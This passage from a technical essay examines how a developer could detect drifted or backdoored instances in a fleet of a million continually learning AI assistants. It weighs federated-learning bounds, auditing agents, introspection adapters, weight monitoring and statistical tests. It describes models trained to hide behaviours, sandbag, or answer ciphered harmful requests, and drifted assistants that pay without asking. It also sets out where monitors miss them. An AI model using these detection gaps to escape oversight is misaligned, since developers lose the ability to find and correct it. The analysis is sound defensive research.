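c × δζ² / μ

The error is the amount by which the shared model does worse on the honest participants' data than the best possible model would. The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the share of participants that are faulty.
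- ζ² limits how much the honest participants differ. It is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient (the direction and size of the change its data call for) and the average honest gradient.
- μ describes how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from its best setting.
- c is a fixed constant.

The error can vanish only if nobody is faulty or all honest participants are alike. Otherwise it remains however long the training runs.

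The proof compares two situations. Let x be how freely a shared model discusses exploits. Of 100 participants, 90 send updates that favour x = 0 and 10 send updates that favour x = 10. If the 10 are honest specialists, such as security firms, the best setting for all 100 is the average, 1. If the 10 are impostors, the best setting for the honest participants is 0. The server receives the same 100 updates in both situations, so it has to choose the same x. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both. If the 10 favoured x = 20 instead, that error would be 1, and the loss would be four times as large because it grows with the square of the error.

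Experiments show the same confusion between honest and faulty participants. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits, using standard methods that protect against faulty participants by favouring typical updates. One method, which takes the median of each number across the updates, reached 98% accuracy when participants had similar data but 80% when they had different digits. No participant was faulty in this test; the method lost accuracy because it ignored honest participants with rarer digits. In another test, 5 of 25 participants were faulty and copied an honest one. No filter can distinguish a copy from the original, and one method's accuracy was 90% when participants had similar data but 37% when their data differed.

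The paper's remedy, bucketing, puts participants into random groups and averages each group's updates before filtering, which makes the inputs more alike. It raised the median method's result from 80% to 96%. However, one faulty participant can spoil its whole group's average, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of size s can multiply the faulty share by s. More importantly for a fleet, averaging protects a shared model by hiding the differences between individuals, which a developer needs to see to find the tutor's assistant.

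### How far the federated result carries over

The bound concerns damage to a shared model, whereas a developer checking a fleet wants to know which instances have drifted. If one assistant in 10,000 has drifted, δ is tiny and so is the unavoidable damage to an average, yet all 100 drifted assistants in a fleet of a million may go undetected. The bound also describes a worst case in which impostors imitate specialists perfectly. A drifted assistant isn't trying to imitate anyone, and other tests may reveal it.

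The argument from two identical situations does carry over. If the firm's assistant and the tutor's assistant give the same replies to every test, the developer can't tell them apart from those replies and has to look at something else. A fleet's developer can often do this. The federated server receives only updates, while a developer may have access to an assistant's notes or the customer's account, as far as privacy rules allow.

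Later work suggests that the original bound is also a poor guide to ordinary cases. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) criticise its assumption of a fixed limit on how much honest participants differ, which fails even for simple regression problems. In one of their experiments, seven honest participants each had a single, different data point and three others were faulty, yet a robust method succeeded, which the older theory could not explain. Under their more realistic assumption, differences between honest participants can still lower the share of faulty participants that can be tolerated. That share must stay below 1/(2 + h), where h (B² in the paper) describes how quickly honest participants' disagreement grows with the size of their average gradient. The limit is one half when h is 0, a third when h is 1, and a tenth when h is 8.

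Personalised federated learning is closer to a fleet of instances that learn separately, because each participant ends up with its own model and uses the others' data only to improve it. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) reports that here too, the error that faulty participants cause grows with the differences between participants and can cancel the whole benefit of collaborating.

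Karimireddy and colleagues also showed how their bound can be avoided. If one setting suits every honest participant, their updates become more alike as training approaches it, and faulty updates become easier to spot. In a fleet, the equivalent is behaviour that every user should want. Healthy instances ought to agree about not leaking passwords, however different their users are, so peers are a good reference for that. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divided image-recognition models into a common part and a personal part. Participants shared an adapter but kept their own final classifiers, and average accuracy was better than when they shared everything. The experiment did not measure how easily a faulty participant could be found, but it suggests that such a division is workable. Replies to requests for exploits belong in the personal part, because the firm and the tutor need different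 replies to the same words.

### Groups of similar users

One solution is to compare each instance only with instances that do similar work. An assistant that fulfils 60 exploit requests in 100 would stand out among tutors' assistants, which fulfil perhaps 5 on average, but would be ordinary among security firms' assistants. Grouping therefore solves the problem in this example, provided that the developer groups instances by what their users do.

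Grouping instances by how they behave would give the opposite result. The tutor's assistant behaves like a security firm's, so it would join that group and look normal there. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023), which groups participants by their gradients, shows how simpler methods of this kind go wrong. In one constructed example, one participant is stuck at a point where its gradient is zero, and another has reached its own best setting, where the gradient is also zero. The simpler method groups them together because both gradients are zero, although they have stopped at different points and need different models. The stuck participant then never reaches its best setting.

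Werner and colleagues designed a method that rechecks similarity at every step. When members of a group have data of the same kind, the expected squared error in the method's estimate of the group's centre is at most a constant times

σ²/n + σ³/Δ + βσΔ

Here n is the number of members in the group, σ² is the variance of individual members around the group's centre, Δ is the minimum distance between the centres of different groups, and β is the share of all participants that are malicious. The first term would remain even if the correct groups were known, and it grows as groups shrink. The second term arises from having to discover the groups, and the third from malicious participants.

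Suppose 20,000 of the million assistants work for tutors. Comparing a maths tutor's assistant with a computing tutor's is still rather crude, so the developer divides them by ten subjects, four age ranges and five languages into 200 groups, averaging 100 members each. The healthy members of each group are more alike, but if their spread stayed the same, the random error in a group's average would be 14 times as large as for all 20,000. Finer groups help only if they reduce the spread by more than they increase this error.

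Small groups are also easier to overwhelm. The guarantee that Werner and colleagues prove requires that malicious participants make up roughly no more of the total than the group does. A group of 100 and the 100 drifted assistants each make up 0.01% of the fleet, which is about the limit. If the drifted assistants all had the same fault and landed in one such group, they would be as numerous as its healthy members. The guarantee also requires smaller groups to lie further apart, and for a group of 100 the distance would have to be on the order of 10,000 times σ. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so real groupings might work without meeting them, but both become harder to meet as groups shrink.

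A group can also drift as a whole. If all penetration testers push back against refusals in the same way, their assistants may all stop checking whether a target's owner has given permission. Comparison with the whole fleet can reveal this as individual drift, but comparison within the group can't, because the drift is common to all its members.

### A written standard of behaviour

Comparing an instance with a written standard requires no earlier or neighbouring system. A standard for exploits might read: "The assistant may write a working exploit for a user whose employer has permission to test the target. For anyone else, it may explain the flaw but must not supply working code." A human or automated judge compares the assistant's replies with this text. The tutor's assistant fails, while the firm's passes with 60 requests fulfilled if its users have permission. The result would be the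 same if the whole fleet had drifted, if the change had taken years, or if the fault had been in the base model from the start. In that last case, resetting the instance would restore the fault.

The judge has to know the facts the standard depends on. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly argue that knowledge, such as a stored key, and affordances, such as tools and permissions, affect what a system does in particular situations but don't fit into a behavioural profile that summarises its general traits. The two assistants may be equally skilled with exploits and equally ready to share them, and differ only in who is asking and what that person is allowed to do. The judge also needs to get these facts from a source the assistant can't write to, such as the customer's contract. If the judge relied on the memory of the tutor's assistant, it would read that the user is a security professional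 and pass the assistant.

A standard for a fleet also needs a part that differs between customers, because the rules that Chen's agents lost were mostly company-specific. The developer can write the general part, but each customer has to supply its own rules and keep them current.

Nobody can write rules for every possible change. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" conversational style. Hardly anyone would have thought to write a rule about goblins, but a comparison with the earlier model could have revealed the change. Failing a test against the standard also doesn't explain why an instance changed. To find out when the tutor's assistant began to supply exploits, and which of its notes led it to do so, the developer still needs to examine the assistant's snapshots and replay its tasks.

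## What it costs to check every instance

Whichever reference a developer chooses, someone has to compare every instance with it. In the fleet of a million assistants, 100 have drifted, and each of those pays without asking on one in a thousand payment queries. A tester who gives a drifted assistant ten payment queries will almost certainly see nothing wrong.

If a fault appears with probability p on each relevant query, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is

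1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001, this chance reaches 95% at about 3,000 queries. The number needed is roughly 3/p, so a fault ten times as rare needs ten times as many queries. At 3,000 queries per assistant, checking the whole fleet once takes 3 billion queries and finds about 95 of the 100 drifted assistants, or one for every 32 million queries.

If each user makes one payment query a day, an assistant would take more than eight years to receive 3,000 of them. The tester has to run them on a copy whose learning is paused, or the assistant may fill its memory with notes about the test. The result applies only to the copied state, while the assistant keeps learning. And 3,000 queries are enough only if the tester already suspects a problem with payments. If only one test query in 50 involves a payment, the tester needs 150,000 queries per assistant.

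### False alarms and repeat tests

A real check misses some drifted assistants and flags some sound ones. We have ignored both errors so far. Suppose a check flags 90% of drifted assistants (its sensitivity) and 1% of sound ones (its false-positive rate). One round then flags 90 drifted assistants and about 10,000 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also hard to achieve, because an automatic judge checks 3,000 replies from each assistant. If one bad reply is enough to flag an assistant, the judge can wrongly mark only about one harmless reply in 300,000 as bad. Requiring two bad replies raises that limit to about one in 20,000, but 3,000 queries then catch only 80% of drifted assistants, even if the judge identifies every bad reply.

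The obvious remedy is to test the flagged assistants again. If each round's errors are independent of the last, this works well:

| Round | Assistants tested | Queries | Drifted assistants flagged | Sound assistants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 billion | 90 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 10,089 | 30 million | 81 | 100 |
| 3 | 181 | 0.5 million | 73 | 1 |

The repeats add only about 1% to the cost. However, they wrongly clear some drifted assistants that the first round caught, and they don't find any of the ten it missed.

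But errors often aren't independent. A user may have given standing approval for payments to certain suppliers, and a judge without a record of that approval will flag those payments every time. If half of the false alarms have lasting causes like this, about 5,000 sound assistants will still be flagged however many times the check is repeated. People would need about 1,700 hours to clear them at 20 minutes each. A different kind of check, such as looking up which payments the user has approved, would help more than another 3,000 queries.

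Nearly all the queries are made in the first round, so reducing them there would save the most. Even a quite inaccurate screen can be worth using. Suppose a quick screen catches 90% of drifted assistants and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Almost all its flags are wrong, but it cuts the number of assistants that need the full test to about 100,000 and the number of queries to 300 million.

### Automated investigators

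A tester who doesn't know what to look for can have another AI system investigate each instance. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such investigators, made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained further not to admit to the behaviour.

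The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own, then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess matches the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best of the added tools. With that tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text rather than replying as an assistant.

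Results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Some tools made results worse. When the agent could read transcripts from another automated auditor, it questioned the target less and pursued ideas from the transcripts.

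An investigation of this kind takes far less compute than running 3,000 queries for every possible fault. The agent would write 25 billion tokens to investigate a million assistants. But every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the agent always makes ten guesses. In the fleet, it would make about ten million guesses about sound assistants, and AuditBench doesn't measure how many of those would look convincing.

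### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter intended to make fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. The adapter can be added to any model fine-tuned from the same base, so a developer with many instances only has to train it once, then attach it to each instance and ask questions.

To train it, the researchers first made hundreds of models with known behaviours:

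| Kind of behaviour | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors (behaviour that needs a trigger) | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Simple rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
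| Harmful behaviour, often among harmless quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |

Each model came with general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and answers that correctly described its behaviour. The first stage of training minimises

L(A) = −E[ log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A) ]

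Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the adapter that gives model i its behaviour, A is the introspection adapter, x is the question, y is the correct description, and E is the average over all models and questions. Training changes only A, to make y more probable. Because the same A has to work for every model, it can't just memorise one description and has to use whatever Δᵢ has changed.

A further stage aims to reduce invented reports. The researchers applied the adapter to models they had held back and had a judge score each report from 1 to 10. They then paired reports so that the better one scored at least 7 and at least 2 points higher than the other, and trained the adapter to prefer the better one.

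On AuditBench, an investigator using the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, which would reduce the lead to one point. Without an investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. That shows broad coverage, but a model counted even if many of the adapter's other descriptions of it were wrong.

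The adapter also worked on an attack that is hard to spot in training data. Shenoy and colleagues taught nine models a cipher using harmless text, then fine-tuned them on encrypted harmful requests and answers. The models behaved normally unless a request was in cipher. The adapter's reports never mentioned the cipher, but when another model condensed them into five guesses, the guesses in 57.8% of runs included a willingness to answer harmful requests. For seven of the nine models, at least one run in five succeeded.

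Sandbagging was harder to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute had supplied two sandbagging models for an earlier exercise, in which ten detection methods failed. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The details were usually wrong and followed the adapter's training examples, including the passwords. The researchers had no harmless model of the same size as a control, so they don't know how often such a model would claim to sandbag.

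Suppose that sound assistants also falsely claim to be sandbagging 15.8% of the time, and that the 100 drifted assistants really are sandbagging. If a developer asked each assistant one question and flagged every one that claimed to be sandbagging, it would flag 33 drifted assistants and about 158,000 sound ones. Asking 100 questions would separate the two groups well if all sound assistants made false claims at the same rate. But if some made them twice as often as others, those would look just like the drifted ones.

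False reports are the method's main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues found that it tends to falsely report behaviours from its training set when a model has none of them, especially when they attached it to the base model itself. In a fleet where 9,999 instances in 10,000 are sound, nearly every check is of a model with none of these behaviours.

### Missed and invented reports

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour, in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted the share of questions that produced at least one correct report. This share was 100% for a model that slips French phrases into English replies, but zero for one that switches to French entirely when a trigger appears. Retraining the first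 model on the same data with different LoRA settings cut the result from nearly perfect to almost nothing. Across all eight models, 59% of the adapter's answers described a behaviour that the model didn't have.

These models were much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter ones in the main experiments, and Shenoy and colleagues found that the method works better on larger models. But a developer who relied on the method would not know in advance which faults it would miss.

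Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate reporting adapter for each model. Their method compares the model's internal activity on its own fine-tuning data with its activity on neutral requests, then trains the adapter to keep the difference active while the model answers questions about itself. The training also keeps the model describing its behaviour instead of acting it out. Average coverage rose from 39% to 66% of questions, and invented reports fell to 29% of answers.

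For a fleet, this gives up the main advantage of the original method. Training takes up to 200 steps per model, or up to 200 million steps for a million instances. The developer also needs the data each instance learned from, which may be a user's private messages.

In an experiment that also matters for gradual drift, they trained reporting adapters for successive versions of the model that learns to switch to French. While the habit was weak (up to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1), at most 8% of questions got a correct report. Once the habit reached 0.70, more than half did. If other behaviours follow this pattern, self-reports will reveal drift only after most of it has happened.

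In all these experiments, researchers had implanted the behaviour on purpose or chosen training data known to produce it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary drift in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 adapters that people had published for many purposes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They gave each adapted model and its base model 1,523 harmful requests, and measured how safety had changed in each of 13 categories, such as cyberattacks or fraud. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

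The standard type of adapter was right 47.0% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 43.6% on Gemma3-12B when tested on models and categories that were not in its training data. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. A new design, which processes the base model's activity separately from the changes due to fine-tuning, scored 56.3% and 51.9%.

Accuracy somewhat understates the adapters' usefulness, because a constant answer can never pick out the risky models. On a score that weights the three answers equally, the new design beat the constant answer by 43.5 to 21.7 on Qwen, but only by 26.3 to 22.5 on Gemma. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity did about as well overall as the introspection adapters, though the classifiers can't describe a change in words. Yoshida and colleagues suggest using self-reports as a quick first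 check before a full safety test, and these results don't justify relying on them for more than that. Their adapters came from one-off fine-tuning, so even this study doesn't cover instances that change a little every week.

### Screening weights and activations

A developer who holds each instance's adapter can also examine it directly. For each weight matrix W, the change since release is

ΔW = W(instance) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

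The right-hand side, a singular value decomposition, splits the change into parts and orders them by size. Each part pushes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in a direction u. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the 20 largest parts for two matrices in every layer and monitor the activations along their u directions while the model runs. They record the lowest and highest alignment between the activations and each direction during a period of ordinary traffic. A later query raises an alarm if its alignment with any direction falls outside the recorded range.

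This method works well against backdoors, which ordinary traffic almost never triggers. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered replies and fewer than 1% of ordinary queries. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of triggered replies. Zhong and Raghunathan think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary traffic. The method could miss a drifted habit for the same reason. If an assistant often makes payments without asking, the activity behind that habit becomes part of its normal range.

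Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce 5,000 false alarms a day in a fleet that handles a million payment queries a day, compared with one real incident every ten days. The normal ranges also take time to learn. The chance that query number n sets a new minimum or maximum for one direction is about 2/n, so with t directions the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 queries per instance. The real rate is usually lower, because one odd query tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

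*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) describes a way to screen adapters without running the model. Paul trained 38 adapters for a small Llama model, some with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers and others with rewards for harmful or unhelpful ones. A simple classifier used the size, shape and direction of the weight changes to separate sound adapters from drifted ones, and it made no mistakes on the 11 adapters held back for testing.

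The result is weaker than it looks because the sound and drifted adapters came from different training methods, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the method. When Paul trained it on one type of drifted adapter and tested it on adapters made by inserting a direction directly into the weights, it rated all of these healthier than any adapter of the first type. Instances in a fleet would normally all learn by the same method, which would avoid this failure, but the classifier would also lose any help it got from the difference in methods.

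Across 24 adapters, Paul's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests fulfilled, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If that held for naturally drifted adapters, the scores might be good enough to decide which instances to test first.

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can also show what it was trained on. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an agent that used such comparisons to infer the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. They warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, which may make implanted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Months of varied work with one user would probably leave fainter traces.

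None of the experiments on these tools involved drift that was unintended, gradual and specific to one instance's history:

| Method | What researchers tested it on | Work per instance |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Implanted behaviours | One investigation of 25,000 tokens |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Implanted behaviours | About 100 questions |
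| Separate reporting adapters (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | Implanted behaviours, some of which spread beyond the training data | Up to 200 training steps, then questions |
| Introspection adapters for side effects (Yoshida and colleagues) | Unplanned safety changes after one-off fine-tuning | A question per safety category |
| Monitoring along weight changes (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Backdoors, deliberate removal of knowledge, developers' own fine-tuning | One analysis of the weights, then constant monitoring |
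| Classifier on weight changes (Paul) | Deliberately drifted adapters | One analysis of the weights |

### Reading the memory store

In most of today's fleets, the instances share their weights and differ only in their notes. The weight change ΔW is then zero for every instance, so a tool that examines weight changes has nothing to find. But the notes are usually in plain language, and Pacchiardi and colleagues list human-readable memory among the safeguards that could complement their own proposals. A developer could have a monitoring model read every instance's notes and flag any that seem false, harmful or too broad.

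Reading every assistant's notes would take little compute. If an assistant keeps 200 notes of 50 words each, the monitor reads 10,000 words per assistant. Running 3,000 test queries at a few hundred words each would take about 100 times as much text. After the first reading, the monitor needs to read only the notes that have changed.

False alarms would again be the main difficulty. The detector that Pan and colleagues built for harmful notes wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones at one setting. At that rate, a sound assistant with 200 notes would have about 20 false flags, and practically every assistant in the fleet would be flagged. To flag only 1% of sound assistants, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one harmless note in 20,000.

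The monitor would also miss some kinds of drift because a note's wording doesn't determine how the assistant will act on it. In the experiments by Dabas and colleagues, for example, it would have to predict from a remark about skimming novels that an agent will be careless about checking a product catalogue. It also could not tell whether a note is true, or spot a habit spread across many harmless-looking notes.

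Missing notes are even harder to detect. Chen's agents broke company rules after a summary left those rules out, and a monitor that sees only the summary would miss the omission. The developer would need a separate list of each customer's rules to check that the summary includes them all. That check is simple and could run after every summary.

### Forecasting where an instance is heading

Every method described so far examines an instance's current state, so the developer has to repeat the work as the instance learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest doing most of the work before release. In a trajectory sandbox, evaluators would run many copies of a system through long simulated histories and test them at intervals, as in the 100-copy experiment described earlier. Some histories would follow a script, some would use simulated users who react to the system, and some would let the system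 choose its next input.

Each test yields a training example consisting of the system's state, the inputs that followed, and the behaviour measured later. Ordinary supervised learning on many such examples could produce the predictive monitor discussed earlier as a possible reference. The monitor should also estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and flag instances that are becoming harder to predict.

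Most of the computation would then no longer grow with the size of the fleet. Testing 10,000 simulated histories at 20 points each, with 3,000 queries per test, would take 600 million queries, a fifth of the number needed to test all million assistants once. After that, checking a real assistant would take one forecast. Even rough forecasts could help choose which assistants to test in full. If the 1% of assistants with the highest forecast risk included half of the 100 drifted ones, testing that 1% would take 30 million queries and find about 48 drifted assistants.

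Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this but report no experiments, so it is unknown whether a monitor could do it well. As precedent, they cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window, but a context window holds a much shorter history than months of stored notes. They also warn that a system might recognise the sandbox as a test and behave differently there.

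It is also hard to train a monitor to forecast rare drift. If one ordinary history in 10,000 leads to drift, 10,000 simulated histories will contain one example on average, and more than a third of the time they will contain none. Evaluators could add histories designed to cause drift, but then the monitor would learn to forecast the kinds of drift they had thought of, which may not be the kinds that real users produce.

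## Whether rare outliers escape checks on the whole fleet

Testing every assistant in the fleet of a million takes about 3 billion queries, so most developers would prefer a check on the fleet as a whole that needs fewer queries. A developer may want to know whether the fleet's average behaviour has changed, whether any assistant has drifted, or which ones have, and a check that works for one of these purposes may be useless for the others.

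### Testing a random sample

The obvious cheap check is to pick some assistants at random and test only those, but thoroughly. With 100 drifted assistants in a million, the chance that a sample of m assistants includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − m/1,000,000)^100

For a sample of 1,000 this is 9.5%, so nine times in ten the developer would test 1,000 sound assistants and find nothing wrong. The sample needed for a 95% chance grows quickly as drifted assistants become rarer:

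| Drifted assistants in a million | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Even the sample of 30,000 would contain only about three of the 100 drifted assistants, and the other 97 would stay in use.

If 1,000 randomly chosen assistants are all sound, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the fleet has drifted. That rules out a fleet like B, where one instance in ten had drifted, but a fleet of a million could still contain up to about 3,000 drifted assistants.

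A developer who only wants to know whether any assistant has drifted can use fewer queries by testing more assistants briefly. Thorough tests of 30,000 assistants, at 3,000 queries each, take 90 million queries. Sending 30 queries to each of the million assistants takes 30 million and has the same 95% chance of exposing a drifted one. The thorough tests take more because a drifted assistant misbehaves three times on average in 3,000 queries, and one misbehavior is enough to expose it.

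The brief tests need a judge that almost never errs, though. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in a million as bad, 30 million replies will produce about 30 false alarms and three real ones. The number of false alarms could easily vary by three through chance, so the developer can't tell from the total whether any of the alarms are real.

### What the average misses

Once sound assistants sometimes get bad marks too, the developer has to decide whether there are more bad marks than chance would produce. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study when this is possible. In their model each instance has one score, and we can let higher scores mean worse behaviour. The scale makes the scores of sound instances average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The developer has to choose between two descriptions of the n scores:

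- **No drift.** Every score comes from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- **Rare drift.** Each score comes from N(0, 1) with probability 1 − ε and from N(μ, 1) with probability ε.

Here ε is the share of instances that have drifted, and μ is how far their average score is from that of sound instances, in standard deviations. On a test of 100 harmful requests, a sound instance might refuse 94% on average. Its score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, so an instance with μ = 3 would have a true refusal rate of about 87%.

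The average of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million assistants. If 100 of them have drifted by μ, they raise the average by 0.0001 × μ. With μ = 3, the average moves by less than a third of its standard deviation, which is too little to notice. To move it by three standard deviations, μ would have to be 30, so the drifted assistants would refuse about 23% of the requests instead of 94%.

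Donoho and Jin show that when fewer than about √n instances have drifted (1,000 in a million), they are too few to visibly affect any sum over the whole fleet. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining the results of many tests, fails for this reason. Averages can also miss shared changes. OpenAI's aggregate tests didn't catch GPT-4o becoming sycophantic in 2025, but that was because they didn't measure sycophancy.

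### Counting the extreme scores

Rare drift shows up in the extreme scores, if anywhere. Donoho and Jin start from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist has run 250 tests and is proud that 11 came out significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey called this kind of second look "higher criticism" and proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would give. Donoho and Jin make the comparison at every significance level α up to some limit and keep the largest result:

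HC = max over α of √n × (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

An assistant's p-value is the chance that a sound assistant would score at least as badly, and F(α) is the share of the fleet with a p-value of α or less. Because the developer applies the formula at every level α, they don't need to know in advance how many assistants have drifted or how far.

Suppose the 100 drifted assistants have μ = 3. About 1,350 sound assistants score above 3 by chance, give or take 37, so the 50 drifted ones that also do are barely noticeable. Only about 3.4 sound assistants score above 4.5, while 6.7 drifted ones do, so the developer sees about ten scores instead of the three or four expected by chance. Donoho and Jin found it surprising that the best place to look is further out than the typical drifted score. This happens because the number of sound scores falls faster than the number of drifted ones as the threshold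 rises.

An earlier result by the statistician Yuri Ingster, which Donoho and Jin put into their own notation, gives the point at which drift becomes too faint for any method. Write ε as n^(−β) and μ as √(2r ln n). As n grows, reliable detection is possible when r is above the following boundary and impossible when it is below:

- ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

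Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary. For 100 drifted assistants in a million, β is 2/3 and the boundary is at r = 1/6, so μ must be at least √(2 × 1/6 × 13.8), or about 2.1.

Identifying which assistants have drifted takes a larger μ than detecting that some have. Donoho and Jin mark a separate "estimable region" for this, and a counting argument shows roughly where it begins. If the developer lists every assistant that scores above μ, the list will include half of the drifted ones and, ignoring slowly growing factors, n^(1−r) sound ones. The whole fleet contains n^(1−β) drifted assistants, so they outnumber the sound ones on the list only if r is greater than β, which here means that μ is above 4.3. When μ is 4.3, the list holds about 50 drifted assistants and 9 sound ones. When μ is 2.1, it holds 50 drifted assistants and about 16,000 sound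 ones.

A single drifted assistant has to stand out from the worst scores that chance produces among a million sound ones. In this limiting case, β is 1 and μ has to reach √(2 ln n), which is about 5.3 when n is one million.

| What the developer wants to know | μ needed | Refusal rate of a drifted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Has the average moved, if 100 have drifted? | 30 | 23% |
| Has any assistant drifted, if 100 have? | 2.1 | 89% |
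| Which assistants have drifted, if 100 have? | 4.3 | 84% |
| Has any assistant drifted, if only one has? | 5.3 | 82% |

The last three figures are limits for very large fleets, and a million assistants are too few to get close to 2.1. At that distance, about 9 sound assistants and 1.6 drifted ones score above 4.3, and the 9 varies by chance by about 3, which is more than the drifted ones add. Donoho and Jin warn that near the boundary the required number of scores can become enormous. In one faint case they calculate, the expected signal from ten billion scores would still be smaller than what chance alone tends to produce. A more realistic requirement for this fleet is μ = 3, where a developer who raised the alarm at eight or more scores above 4.5 would catch the drift about 79% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

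When 100 assistants in a million have drifted, watching only the worst score has a theoretical limit of 2.2, almost as good as higher criticism's. Higher criticism has a clearer advantage when drift is fainter and more common, such as when 1,000 assistants have each drifted a little.

The theory allows each instance only one score, but a developer can test again. With μ = 2.1, the developer could give each of the 16,000 or so assistants that score above 2.1 nine times as many requests. Random error would shrink to a third, so the drifted assistants among them would stand out by 6.4 times the random error. If the errors in the two tests are independent, this would identify about half of all the drifted assistants with hardly any false alarms, and it would add only 14% to the number of requests.

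All these methods need a score for every assistant, which at 100 requests each takes 100 million requests. They also work only if the fault shows up within those 100 requests. An assistant that pays without asking on one payment query in a thousand would average only 0.1 more failures per 100 payment queries than a sound one. If sound assistants failed six times in 100 for harmless reasons, μ would be about 0.04, and no statistical method could find the drifted ones.

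### When sound assistants differ

The calculations assume that the scores are independent and that sound assistants' scores follow a known normal distribution, but neither assumption is quite true of a fleet.

The normal curve already fits a test of 100 requests poorly at the extremes. With that curve, about two sound assistants in a million would be expected to fail to refuse 17 or more requests, but the exact binomial calculation gives 93, nearly as many as there are drifted assistants. A developer can correct this by computing p-values from the exact distribution. Donoho and Jin show that higher criticism also works for several kinds of score that aren't normal.

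The developer will find it harder to estimate how much the scores of sound assistants vary. If the true spread is a tenth larger than the developer believes, about 22 sound assistants, rather than the expected 3.4, will score above 4.5, and the developer will raise a false alarm. Sound assistants also differ for good reasons, because they have learned different work. If their true refusal rates vary as much as chance makes their scores vary, an assistant that refuses 87% of requests stands out by 2.1 standard deviations instead of 3. Asking more questions reduces the chance variation but not the real differences. Comparing assistants that do similar work would help, though small groups limit how much.

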